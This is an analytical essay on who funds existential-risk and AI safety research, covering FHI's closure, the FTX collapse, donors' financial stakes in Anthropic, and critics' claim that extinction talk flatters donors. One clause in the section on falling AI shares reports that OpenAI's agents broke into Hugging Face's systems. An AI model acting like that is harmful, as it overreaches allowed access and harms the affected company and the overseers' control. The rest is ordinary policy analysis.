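Bostrom won a €2 million Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, so academic funders could support this subject to some extent. But the council gives these grants to established researchers with a strong record over the previous ten years, and Bostrom could hardly have competed for one when FHI opened. A decade later he had a bestseller and a long list of publications, most of them from an institute that Martin's money had started.

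The project was also recognisable as scholarship. Its subject was how governments and others should decide under extreme uncertainty, and whether they could do better than the precautionary principle, the rule that one should avoid an action that might cause grave harm. Many philosophers and lawyers study this with no interest in extinction.

The grant was worth about £1.5 million, nearly the same as Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI, so for a short time a public funder and a technology donor were giving the institute similar amounts. Open Philanthropy later came back with £13.3 million, and the public funder did not. The poor fit with academic funding explains why FHI needed a private donor in 2005, but its dependence in 2018 owed more to how much the donor was willing to give.

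The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million for its Cambridge centre, which opened in 2016, is a bigger exception. But CSER claims to have helped establish that centre, and CSER already had its own donors. The centre also studies AI's present effects, which reviewers can observe. Technology money may have built up the people and reputation that a traditional foundation was later willing to support. However, interest in AI was rising everywhere in those years, and Leverhulme might have funded such a centre anyway.

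Donors from outside technology could also give far more than Leverhulme. Stephen Schwarzman, who made his fortune in private equity, gave Oxford £150 million, according to IT Pro's *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research*. That is about ten times the total of Open Philanthropy's two grants to FHI. But the money was for an institute on the ethics of AI, a subject with a more settled academic home than existential risk. A large university can house such an institute among its existing philosophers and computer scientists.

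### The collapse of FTX

For a few months, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed to be the field's second very large funder. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and said it might give as much as $1 billion that year. By September it reported having committed about $160 million. Ough describes a summer when every other person in FHI's building seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning their giving.

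FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Some recipients had already hired staff or left other jobs because they expected the money. Open Philanthropy, already the field's largest funder, invited them to apply for grants that month. This helped some of them but also made Open Philanthropy even more important to the field.

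Money already received was also at risk. When a company fails, the people managing its bankruptcy can sometimes demand the return of gifts it made while insolvent, to repay its creditors. This is called a clawback, and the risk of one could keep a careful organisation from spending money it already had. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's new managers also sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco.

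The damage was uneven. MIRI lists only $132,226 from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, less than 1% of the amount it lists from Open Philanthropy. FHI could not easily have taken large new sums because it was under a fundraising freeze for much of the period. It suffered mainly in reputation, through its close ties to effective altruism.

The collapse is good evidence that relying on a few fortunes is financially dangerous, especially when a fortune consists of one volatile asset. We can learn little from it about the content of research, since the fund lasted nine months and few projects could have started and finished in that time. The fund also added less variety than a second donor might suggest, because Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had worked at both FHI and Open Philanthropy. An applicant who had failed to convince Open Philanthropy might have received much the same judgement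 from the new fund.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of money. In its closing statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's explanation was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The university said publicly only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research, and it added nothing when Ough sent detailed questions. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute therefore comes from FHI's side.

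Former staff describe a growing mismatch between FHI and the faculty. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals and hired people to teach established subjects for decades, while FHI wanted to recruit quickly and change topics. One administrator counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay to expand FHI's Covid forecasts. Jan Kulveit, who led the work, told Ough that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he wanted to hire outside software engineers.

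FHI's managers share the blame, even according to people who admired them. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that the institute constantly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, wrote in his August 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also accepts that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

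In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the conflict, though it probably made FHI harder to defend.

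FHI's closure is evidence that a donor's power has limits. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to put the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor, and staff told Ough that the university did not take this well. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in the field and had given what was then the biggest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, but it could not get FHI the freedom it wanted or keep the institute open.

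Donor money may also have made FHI's quarrel with the faculty worse. In its early years FHI had to produce work that academic funders and the faculty would recognise. Ough writes that the gap with the faculty widened as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told him that the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world" more than widely cited papers. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and also had close links to effective altruism, did more conventional academic work and outlasted FHI. The faculty apparently accepted research on the far future, at least when it was done in a conventional way.

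FHI's largest team had already left Oxford University in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It studied how governments and companies should manage AI, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Several other researchers, including Ord, later joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no tie to the university, which therefore has no obligation to support it if a donor withdraws.

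## What do wealthy donors stand to gain or lose?

A centre without university support lasts only as long as its donors are willing to fund it, so their motives matter. Several of the largest donors to AI safety have also owned shares in AI companies. Owning shares in a cautious AI company gives a donor a financial reason to support some safety work and to oppose a halt to AI development. Jaan Tallinn, who owns such shares, has still campaigned for a halt.

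### Seven possible motives

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but different motives predict different behaviour.

| Motive | What to expect from the donor |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Gives before the cause is popular and accepts losses for its sake |
| Satisfaction of giving | Keeps giving even when others have the cause covered |
| Standing among peers | Picks the causes that friends and colleagues respect |
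| Public reputation | Announces gifts and avoids recipients who might embarrass him |
| Tax relief | Gives shares that have risen in value, in years of high income, to any cause that qualifies |
| Influence over regulation | Pays for policy work on rules that affect his companies |
| Protection of investments | Avoids recipients whose success would lower the value of his shares |

The economist James Andreoni called the second motive "warm glow". In his model a donor's wellbeing depends on three quantities:

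U = U(x, G, g)

A purely altruistic donor cares only about what she spends on herself and the total that everyone gives to the cause. If a stranger gives another million, the total rises without her help, and she can use some of her own money elsewhere. A donor who feels a warm glow also values her own gift for its own sake, so the stranger's gift is a poor substitute for hers and she cuts back less.

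Some people in effective altruism clearly do think about G. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, considered what an Anthropic stock market listing would mean for his donations. According to Transformer, he reasoned that if a lot of money will reach his favoured charities next year, a dollar is worth more to them now. A donor who wanted only the warm glow of giving would have no reason to make that calculation.

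Tax relief makes giving cheaper but not free. Suppose an employee has shares worth $100 that she received for almost nothing. She pays 20% tax on gains and 35% on income. If she sells the shares, she keeps $80. If she gives them to charity, the charity gets the full $100 and she saves up to $35 in income tax, so the gift costs her at least $45. Tax relief can explain why donors give shares and when, but not why they choose existential risk, because a gift to a malaria charity would earn the same relief.

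### Reich's case against large foundations, and for them

Tax relief means the public pays for part of each gift. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that this makes the large foundation an odd institution for a democracy. Customers can leave a bad company and voters can remove a bad politician, but nobody can dismiss a donor whose foundation spends money badly.

Elon Musk's foundation is an extreme case. In 2021 he gave it Tesla shares worth $5.7 billion, a gift that tax experts thought could cut his tax bill by more than $2 billion. The foundation held over $14 billion at the end of 2024. It gave away $474 million that year, including $370 million to a Texas charity run by one of Musk's employees, which operates a school near his companies' offices.

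Reich also defends foundations because they can fund long-term experiments. A company needs profits and a politician needs results before the next election, but a foundation can support an uncertain idea for decades. If the idea works, the public can decide whether its government should adopt it.

This defence suited existential-risk research in 2005, because few others would pay for it and nobody could promise quick results. The defence is weaker for a funder that supplies about 71% of a field's philanthropic money, because most of the experiments then depend on one organisation's judgement. It is weaker still for attempts to influence laws already under debate. Forbes India reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's AI grants pay for research, policy advocacy and lobbying.

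### What a shareholder would want

New safety rules could burden someone who owns shares in Anthropic, an AI company known for caution, less than the owner of a small start-up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* put the company's value in late November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 40 times its sales over the previous year, which implies sales of around $37 billion. If a new law required safety tests and reports that cost each developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend just over 0.1% of its sales on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. Anthropic already does much of this work, so its extra cost would be less than $50 million.

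Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, could also help the shareholder. Anthropic has warned that these cheaper models could push down its prices.

A halt would hurt her badly. Investors pay 40 times sales because they expect sales to grow enormously. If a halt persuaded them that Anthropic would stop growing and they valued it at five times sales instead, she would lose 87.5% of her money. An analyst told The Straits Times that even a slowdown in data-centre construction could lower Anthropic's valuation. She would also have reason to dislike stricter rules on copyright or contract labour, which would be less dramatic but would raise Anthropic's costs along with everyone else's.

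If investments drive a donor's giving, we should see generous support for technical research, testing and standards, and little for campaigns to stop AI development. Some alarm about extinction may help a company that promises caution, but enough of it could halt development. AI shareholders therefore don't necessarily profit from talk of extinction in general, despite what critics sometimes suggest.

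Anthropic acknowledged in its listing documents that advanced AI could pose existential risks, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every serious risk, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing.

### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

About a decade ago Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and in 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, which Tuna says was before it was obvious that such companies would make money. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

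In November 2025, Forbes India estimated Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic at $500 million. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year. Tuna said the move would allow any large return to go back into philanthropy and would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". KSL reports that the couple have not disclosed which non-profit holds the shares. NDTV Profit reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, but the later transfer would make little sense unless the couple had held the stake themselves.

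The transfer stops them from profiting personally, but they still have an interest in Anthropic's success because a higher share price means more money for causes they care about. There are also personal ties to the company. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

The stake was also a small part of their wealth. In November 2025 Moskovitz was worth about $11 billion and the couple's foundation held about $10 billion more, so $500 million was around 2% of the total. If the vehicle has kept the shares, they are probably worth several times as much now, but the couple could lose them all and still fund most of what they fund today.

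Tuna explains her concern about AI by comparing it with nuclear power. She says that early accidents led America to regulate the industry "out of existence", and that more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. An Anthropic shareholder would want much the same policy, so her explanation fits both sincere belief and financial interest.

The order of events suggests that belief was at least the original motive, since the gifts to FLI and OpenAI came years before the Anthropic shares. The couple's wider giving also fits poorly with most of the self-interested motives. When Tuna began, many of the experts she consulted told her to fund causes she felt passionate about, and she ignored that advice. The largest share of the couple's money has gone to global health, which does not raise the value of AI shares.

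Coefficient's refusal to fund PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, is the hardest evidence for the donors' defenders to explain. Holly Elmore, who runs the group, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is what one would expect if the donors' shareholdings influenced their grants, but a grantmaker with no shares might also doubt that protests work, or share Tuna's preference for early regulation over prohibition.

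Coefficient is the largest named donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now calls for a halt too. But Coefficient gave most of that money when MIRI was doing mathematical research, so it is weak evidence of whether Coefficient would fund a campaign.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn has put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. He explained why in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, saying "I want to displace money that doesn't care". A company that takes money from an investor worried about the risks needs less from investors who aren't, and the worried investor gets a say in what the company does.

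Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, and he led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. People familiar with the Anthropic investment told CNBC that he did not expect it to be profitable. Investors valued the company at around $461 million at the time, and at about $1.5 trillion by the time it listed. Tallinn's exact holding isn't public, but estimates of his fortune passed $20 billion after the listing.

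By April 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had backed did not sign FLI's pause letter. Anthropic said its policy is not to sign petitions. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn said that individual stakeholders have less say as Anthropic grows. His shares have given him little influence over the company, and he had no direct part in its decision to delay releasing its powerful Mythos model, though he welcomed the delay.

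Émile Torres argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that the people who warn of extinction have done more than anyone to start the race they fear, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. The first example is Tallinn, who by Torres's account put $25 million into Anthropic.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic hardly sped up the AI race if other investors would have stepped in without him, but otherwise it helped to create another competitor. He saw this danger himself, telling Semafor that founding Anthropic was also "proliferation". Torres shows that the investment may have been a mistake, but it is one Tallinn could have made sincerely.

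Tallinn's politics are hard to explain as protection of his investments, because he could lose most of his fortune if governments adopt the rules he wants. He co-founded FLI, signed its pause letter and wants governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models. He told Hsu that he had tried for a while to persuade legislators, had made little progress with the current American administration, and now wants to build public demand for rules.

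A sceptic can reply that he has lost nothing so far by calling for a pause, because no pause has happened. His fund granted about $35 million in 2025, less than 0.2% of his estimated fortune, though he could not easily sell Anthropic shares before November 2026. How much he gives away now that the company is listed will be a better test.

FLI's largest gift, from Vitalik Buterin, fits the shareholder theory better. It came in cryptocurrency, whose value depends much less on the growth of AI companies, so a halt to AI development would threaten Buterin's fortune less than Tallinn's. But he gave it two years before the pause letter, so he can't have been paying for that campaign in particular.

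### Elon Musk

Musk, an early donor to both FLI and OpenAI, signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A newcomer without such a system would lose little from a six-month pause, while the leading laboratories would lose part of their advantage. A pause therefore suited Musk's interests but not those of an Anthropic shareholder. Musk may still have signed sincerely, since he had been calling AI a grave threat for years.

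His motive for suing OpenAI is just as unclear. He accuses the company of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he gave it money, and the trial opened in late April 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that his own stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to QOSHE's *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*. Either a wronged donor or a competitor who wants to weaken the market leader might well sue over that.

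According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk believes he can do more for humanity by leaving his money in his companies than by giving it away. On that view, his roles as donor and competitor don't conflict. But it also means that nobody can tell from his conduct whether he is acting out of public spirit or ordinary business interest.

### Staff who give away shares

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) linked the pledge to chief executive Dario Amodei's fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". At the listing price, each founder would keep about $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, points out that the pledges are voluntary and revocable.

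A founder who keeps the pledge gives up most of his personal interest in the share price but gains a charitable one, because a higher price means more money for the causes he believes in. The more he cares about those causes, the more a halt to AI development would seem to harm them.

More than 60 other current and former employees have made smaller pledges, of at least 10% of their income. That is a small number compared with a workforce of 5,300, though people can give without signing a pledge.

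Companies also benefit from this giving. In November 2025, OpenAI let staff donate shares to charity, after a delay of about 18 months that had frustrated them. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes such schemes as a way to recruit scarce AI specialists.

Anthropic appears to worry that owning its shares affects people's judgement. In August, Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic's interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy. A single anonymous comment is weak evidence about thousands of employees, but the company probably asks because it thinks some people would put the money first.

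The shares could also affect the organisations that check Anthropic's work. Its safety policy of February 2026 recommends independent reviews of AI companies' safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has noted that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to such reviewers. A reviewer could therefore own no Anthropic shares and still depend on donations from shareholders.

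Karnofsky has also argued for helping companies to do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". This is close to what the shareholder theory predicts, though someone who thinks a halt is impossible would say the same. Transformer expects little of the staff's money to reach PauseAI or MIRI, but this is only a forecast, as many of their shares are still locked up.

### When AI shares fall

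Anthropic's shares reached $111.53 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading. By 24 November they had fallen as low as $79.42, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Over those days the value of the founders' pledge fell from about $150 billion to $107 billion. That loss is more than 100 times what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

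How much a fall in share prices hurts a safety budget depends on what else the donor owns. Suppose a donor gives away a fixed fraction of her wealth each year. If a is the share of her wealth in AI companies and those companies lose a fraction d of their value, her giving falls by

a × d

For an Anthropic founder, a is close to 1, so halving the company's share price would halve the founder's giving. Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake made up about 2% of their wealth in November 2025, so the same fall would have cut their giving by only about 1%. Their full exposure to AI is probably larger, because they may own shares in other technology companies that depend on it. If a were 0.5 for them, halving the value of AI companies would cut their giving by a quarter. A foundation can limit such a cut for a few years by spending a larger fraction of its remaining assets.

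Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood relies on Coefficient's money. Because the couple have other wealth, Stan's description does not yet fit Redwood's budget, but it will if Anthropic's founders and staff become the field's main donors. Redwood's case also shows that a conflict of interest can encourage harsher scrutiny, since an Anthropic shareholder has nothing to lose from a critical report on OpenAI.

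Some donors may want their giving to rise and fall with AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and more money is available when safety work is most urgent. If progress stalls, there is less money but also less need for it. This works only while share prices track the danger. Higher interest rates could lower AI shares without making any system safer, and competition from cheap open-weight models could lower them while giving more people access to powerful systems.

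The link also gives the recipients a financial stake in the industry they study. If Ana's centre depended on gifts of Anthropic shares, it would lose much of its income by arguing successfully for a halt, but not by arguing for better testing.

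## Does talk of apocalypse flatter donors in a way that criticism of employers does not?

Several critics argue that extinction research gives technology donors a flattering picture of themselves, which research on their companies' workers would spoil. The argument fits Elon Musk quite well, but his recorded gifts to the centres are small. Most of the largest donors have never run a large workforce. No study seems to have tested whether flattery affects what they fund.

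### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Émile Torres, once a visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made an early version of the argument that talk of apocalypse flatters donors in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres thinks longtermism is popular with the rich because it "tells them exactly what they want to hear": that they needn't worry much about poverty or climate change, and that they are morally better people for attending to something bigger.

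Longtermist arithmetic can make this compliment enormous. If N people could live in the future and a gift lowers the chance of extinction by Δp, the expected number of lives it saves is

lives = N × Δp

Torres takes an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, a gift that lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth a million lives. With 10²⁴ future people, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent on making superintelligent AI safe is worth a trillion lives. At that rate, Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would be worth 10¹⁷ lives. If malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, the same amount spent on nets would save 2,000 people.

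The philosopher Alice Crary puts more weight on where the donors' money came from. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that longtermists treat the economic system that produced these fortunes as off limits to criticism. In her view, this lets donors overlook their part in its injustices and believe that their success has marked them out as "world saviours". In a 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, she extends the charge to effective altruism as a whole, saying it encourages the very rich "to see themselves as the greatest altruists in human history". She lists worker exploitation among the subjects that talk of AI safety leaves out.

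David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, draws the most direct contrast with labour in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*. He writes that longtermism "is meant to assuage the powerful" and gives their business decisions world-historic importance. From a longtermist perspective, he says, "it doesn't matter if Tesla mistreats factory workers". Schneier (2023) draws a similar contrast in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. People who fear extinction picture AI enslaving humanity as in the film *The Matrix*, while their opponents point to contractors doing traumatic, badly paid work for OpenAI in Kenya. He borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have.

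The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang often appears alongside these critics, but he makes a different argument. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts from Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this believable because their own companies behave that way. He mentions Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings as drivers. He argues that the billionaires have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image", and that their fears reveal how they themselves behave.

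Chiang also rejects the idea that the warnings are a ploy to distract the public, because Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had most to gain from one, was complacent about AI. He thinks the fears are probably genuine. He comes closer to the flattery argument when he says that designing a friendly AI is more fun to think about than regulating an industry.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), warning that anyone who looks for resemblances between people and their theories will always find some. As a parody, he suggested that nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because their own work had set one off, in which a discovery about atoms led to a letter to the president and then to the bomb. The flattery argument is open to the same abuse, because it is easy to say afterwards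 that a donor's favourite cause suits his vanity. The argument therefore needs premises that could turn out false.

### The argument in numbered premises

None of these critics sets out the argument formally, but it can be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion:

1. If technology could end humanity, the people who build it are immensely powerful, and a donor who pays to prevent the disaster is a rescuer.
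2. In criticism of pay, injuries or union-busting, the same person is a culprit.
3. People fund work in which they appear in a good light and avoid funding work in which they appear in a bad one.
4. Therefore technology donors fund extinction research and leave labour research unfunded.

Ana's imaginary donor, who made his fortune in an AI company that uses contract workers, fits every step of the argument. He is a rescuer in her study of runaway AI but would have been a culprit in the work of Ben's centre on contract labour. But the conclusion holds for the field only if much of its money comes from people like him. The third premise must also describe a strong tendency, since donors are influenced by their beliefs as well as their vanity.

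Even if all three premises are true, they explain why donors neglect labour better than why they choose extinction risk. Someone who buys malaria nets is also a rescuer and isn't blamed for the disease, and Moskovitz and Tuna have given more to global health than to anything else. A defender of the argument can reply that fighting malaria saves fewer people than preventing extinction would, and gives a software engineer no special role. That is plausible, but it makes flattery a matter of degree, and nobody has measured how much the two causes differ in this respect.

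### What labour disputes ask an owner to give up

In May 2018, while a union was trying to organise Tesla's car plant in California, Musk asked on Twitter why workers would pay union dues and give up their stock options for nothing. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, ruled in 2021 that this was an unlawful threat. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in October 2024, holding that the constitution protected Musk's post. The union wanted a say over pay, safety and discipline, so Musk would have had to share control of the factory.

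Amazon has had disputes over the speed of work as well as unions. In December 2024 a Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also said that an internal Amazon study had linked injuries to the pace of work, and that the company had rejected the changes its own staff proposed. Amazon disputed the findings and said the internal study was flawed. Workers at one of its New York warehouses voted for a union in April 2022, but Amazon challenged the result and refused to bargain.

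A raise of one dollar an hour for a million full-time workers, at 2,000 hours a year each, would cost $2 billion a year. That is twice what Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was raising each year by selling Amazon stock to fund his space company, Blue Origin, according to *The Irreality of Our Tech Industry Titans*.

Better treatment of data labellers would cost much less. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for such material. It agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. Raising pay from $2 to $4 an hour for 1,000 full-time labellers would cost $4 million a year, a trivial sum for a leading AI company.

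If an AI company resists such a small expense, its owners may be protecting something besides money. The labellers' complaint makes the product less impressive, because people had to read horrible text all day before the machine could appear to filter it by itself. The flattery argument is most persuasive here, because little money is at stake and the complaint mainly threatens the owners' good opinion of themselves and their technology.

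| Criticism or request | What it asks for | What the owner would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla union campaign | Recognition and bargaining | Sole control over pay and discipline |
| Amazon warehouse campaigns | Slower targets, more rest, a union contract | Speed, money and sole control |
| Kenyan data labellers' complaints | Better pay and psychological support | A little money, and the impression that the machine works alone |
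| FLI's 2023 pause letter | Six months without training more powerful systems | Part of a lead over competitors |
| MIRI's call for a halt | An end to the development of more advanced AI | The company's main source of growth |
| A centre's request for a grant | Money for research | The grant |

The fair comparison is between a grant for an extinction study and a grant for a labour study, not between the last row and the first three. A donor who funds extinction research has not agreed to follow its recommendations, and an AI owner who did what MIRI recommends would lose far more than one who doubled his labellers' pay. With either grant, the donor pays only for the study. According to the flattery argument, the two grants differ in how the results portray the donor.

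A donor with no large workforce may not appear in a labour study. Moskovitz could pay for research on injuries at Amazon without anyone blaming him for them, and he could even enjoy being the rescuer of Amazon's workers. If donors like him still leave such work to others, embarrassment is a poor explanation. They may think the subject is less important than extinction, as selection would predict.

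### The donors and the employers are mostly different people

Musk's recorded giving is small compared with that of the field's main donors. Crary puts Musk's gifts to FLI at $14 million, about 2% of what Vitalik Buterin gave it and less than 0.5% of the total funding on Weiss-Blatt's map of the field.

| Person | Labour disputes behind the fortune | Recorded support for existential-risk research |
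|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla: union organising | About $14 million to FLI, plus less than $45 million to OpenAI as a non-profit |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon: injuries and union recognition | No known major gift |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Facebook: contract content moderators | The largest source of money, with Cari Tuna |
| Jaan Tallinn | None well known at Skype | About $35 million through his fund in 2025 |
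| Vitalik Buterin | None well known at Ethereum | Cryptocurrency that FLI valued at about $665 million |

If the argument is right, Bezos should be a major donor. He has employed more people than anyone else in the table, and labour critics blame him year after year. He also seems interested in humanity's long-term survival. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) reports that Bezos has long said people must settle space to safeguard humanity. Karpf describes a clock designed to run for 10,000 years, which Bezos is paying for inside a mountain he owns in Texas. But when Harper lists the billionaires who are "quietly bankrolling" existential-risk research, he names Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz, and mentions Bezos only in connection with space.

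Musk has praised longtermist writing more than he has funded it. In 2022 he called MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy". This is good evidence that the ideas appeal to him, but he could say it without giving any money. Crary also quotes him as saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." If he believes that, he can see himself as humanity's rescuer without giving a research centre anything. Flattery might even reduce the centres' income, since Musk and Bezos can both cast themselves as rescuers by spending on their own rockets.

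The critics tend to cite famous tycoons rather than the largest donors. Karpf's essay names Musk, Bezos and Peter Thiel, but not Moskovitz. Crary's 2023 article mentions Moskovitz only in a note, and her 2026 talk leaves him out. In *Billionaires’ Big Plans for Humanity’s Long-Term Future*, Zaitchik (2022) says longtermism matters for its "billionaire politics" and illustrates its appeal with Musk, Thiel and Tallinn. Readers of these pieces could easily picture the typical donor as a harsh employer.

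A looser version of the argument also covers people who profit from badly treated workers without managing them. Moskovitz stopped working at Facebook in 2008, but his fortune came largely from its shares. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who said that watching violent and abusive material had harmed their mental health. Tallinn's wealth now depends heavily on AI, an industry that buys large amounts of labelled data. Both men could find a study of contract labour uncomfortable.

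However, the looser version covers almost anyone with a large portfolio, including foundations that do pay for work on labour. The Ford Foundation, which belongs to the Humanity AI initiative, owes its existence to a car company whose security men beat up union organisers in 1937. It can fund research that would have infuriated Henry Ford, perhaps because his family no longer runs it. That would support the flattery argument, since a living founder might find it harder than an institution does to pay for such criticism.

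The role of rescuer also attracts people who have no fortune to defend. In Menhard's interview *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Torres accuses many longtermist thinkers of "extreme self-importance" and cites Carla Zoe Cremer's complaint that effective altruism's leaders did too little to discourage hero-worship. In Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, the linguist Emily Bender says that the "siren call" of being the hero who saves humanity worked even on Bernie Sanders, who held a public discussion of AI's existential threat in 2026.

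Sanders doesn't fit the rest of the argument well, because if talk of extinction flattered him, it didn't turn him against criticism of employers. He has campaigned for workers throughout his career, and his committee produced the report on injuries at Amazon. A few weeks before the discussion of extinction, he held a press conference with leaders of nurses', teachers' and car workers' unions. Nathalie Maréchal, the guest on Bender and Hanna's programme, attended it and thought the labour leaders' case was excellent.

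Harper shows that the flattering role is also much older than technology fortunes. In the 1920s and 1930s, several British supporters of eugenics worried that humanity might degenerate or die out. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote that man could become "the conscious trustee of Evolution". The physician Charles John Bond speculated in 1928 that higher birth rates among the elite might decide whether the race survived, and compared the poor to cancer cells. Bond cast the educated classes as rescuers and poor people as the threat, a far harsher contrast than any in the modern debate. Harper adds that some of these thinkers opposed capitalist inequality, and he does not regard today's researchers as villains.

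### Is it a compliment to be told that you may kill everyone?

Much writing on AI risk accuses the owners of AI companies of recklessness, a charge that makes an accusation of low pay look mild. At his event on AI's existential threat, where FLI co-founder Max Tegmark spoke, Sanders said that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train without brakes. Newport reports in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years.

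Zuckerberg didn't take such warnings as a compliment. When he met Musk in 2014, he brought Facebook researchers to help persuade him to tone them down. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about the AI industry, takes this story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. According to Metz, Zuckerberg feared that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as dangerous.

*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) collected public statements by other technology leaders. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven, and Bezos called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause extinction, but Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to say so plainly.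 Most of the powerful technologists on Lovely's list did not seem to find the story flattering.

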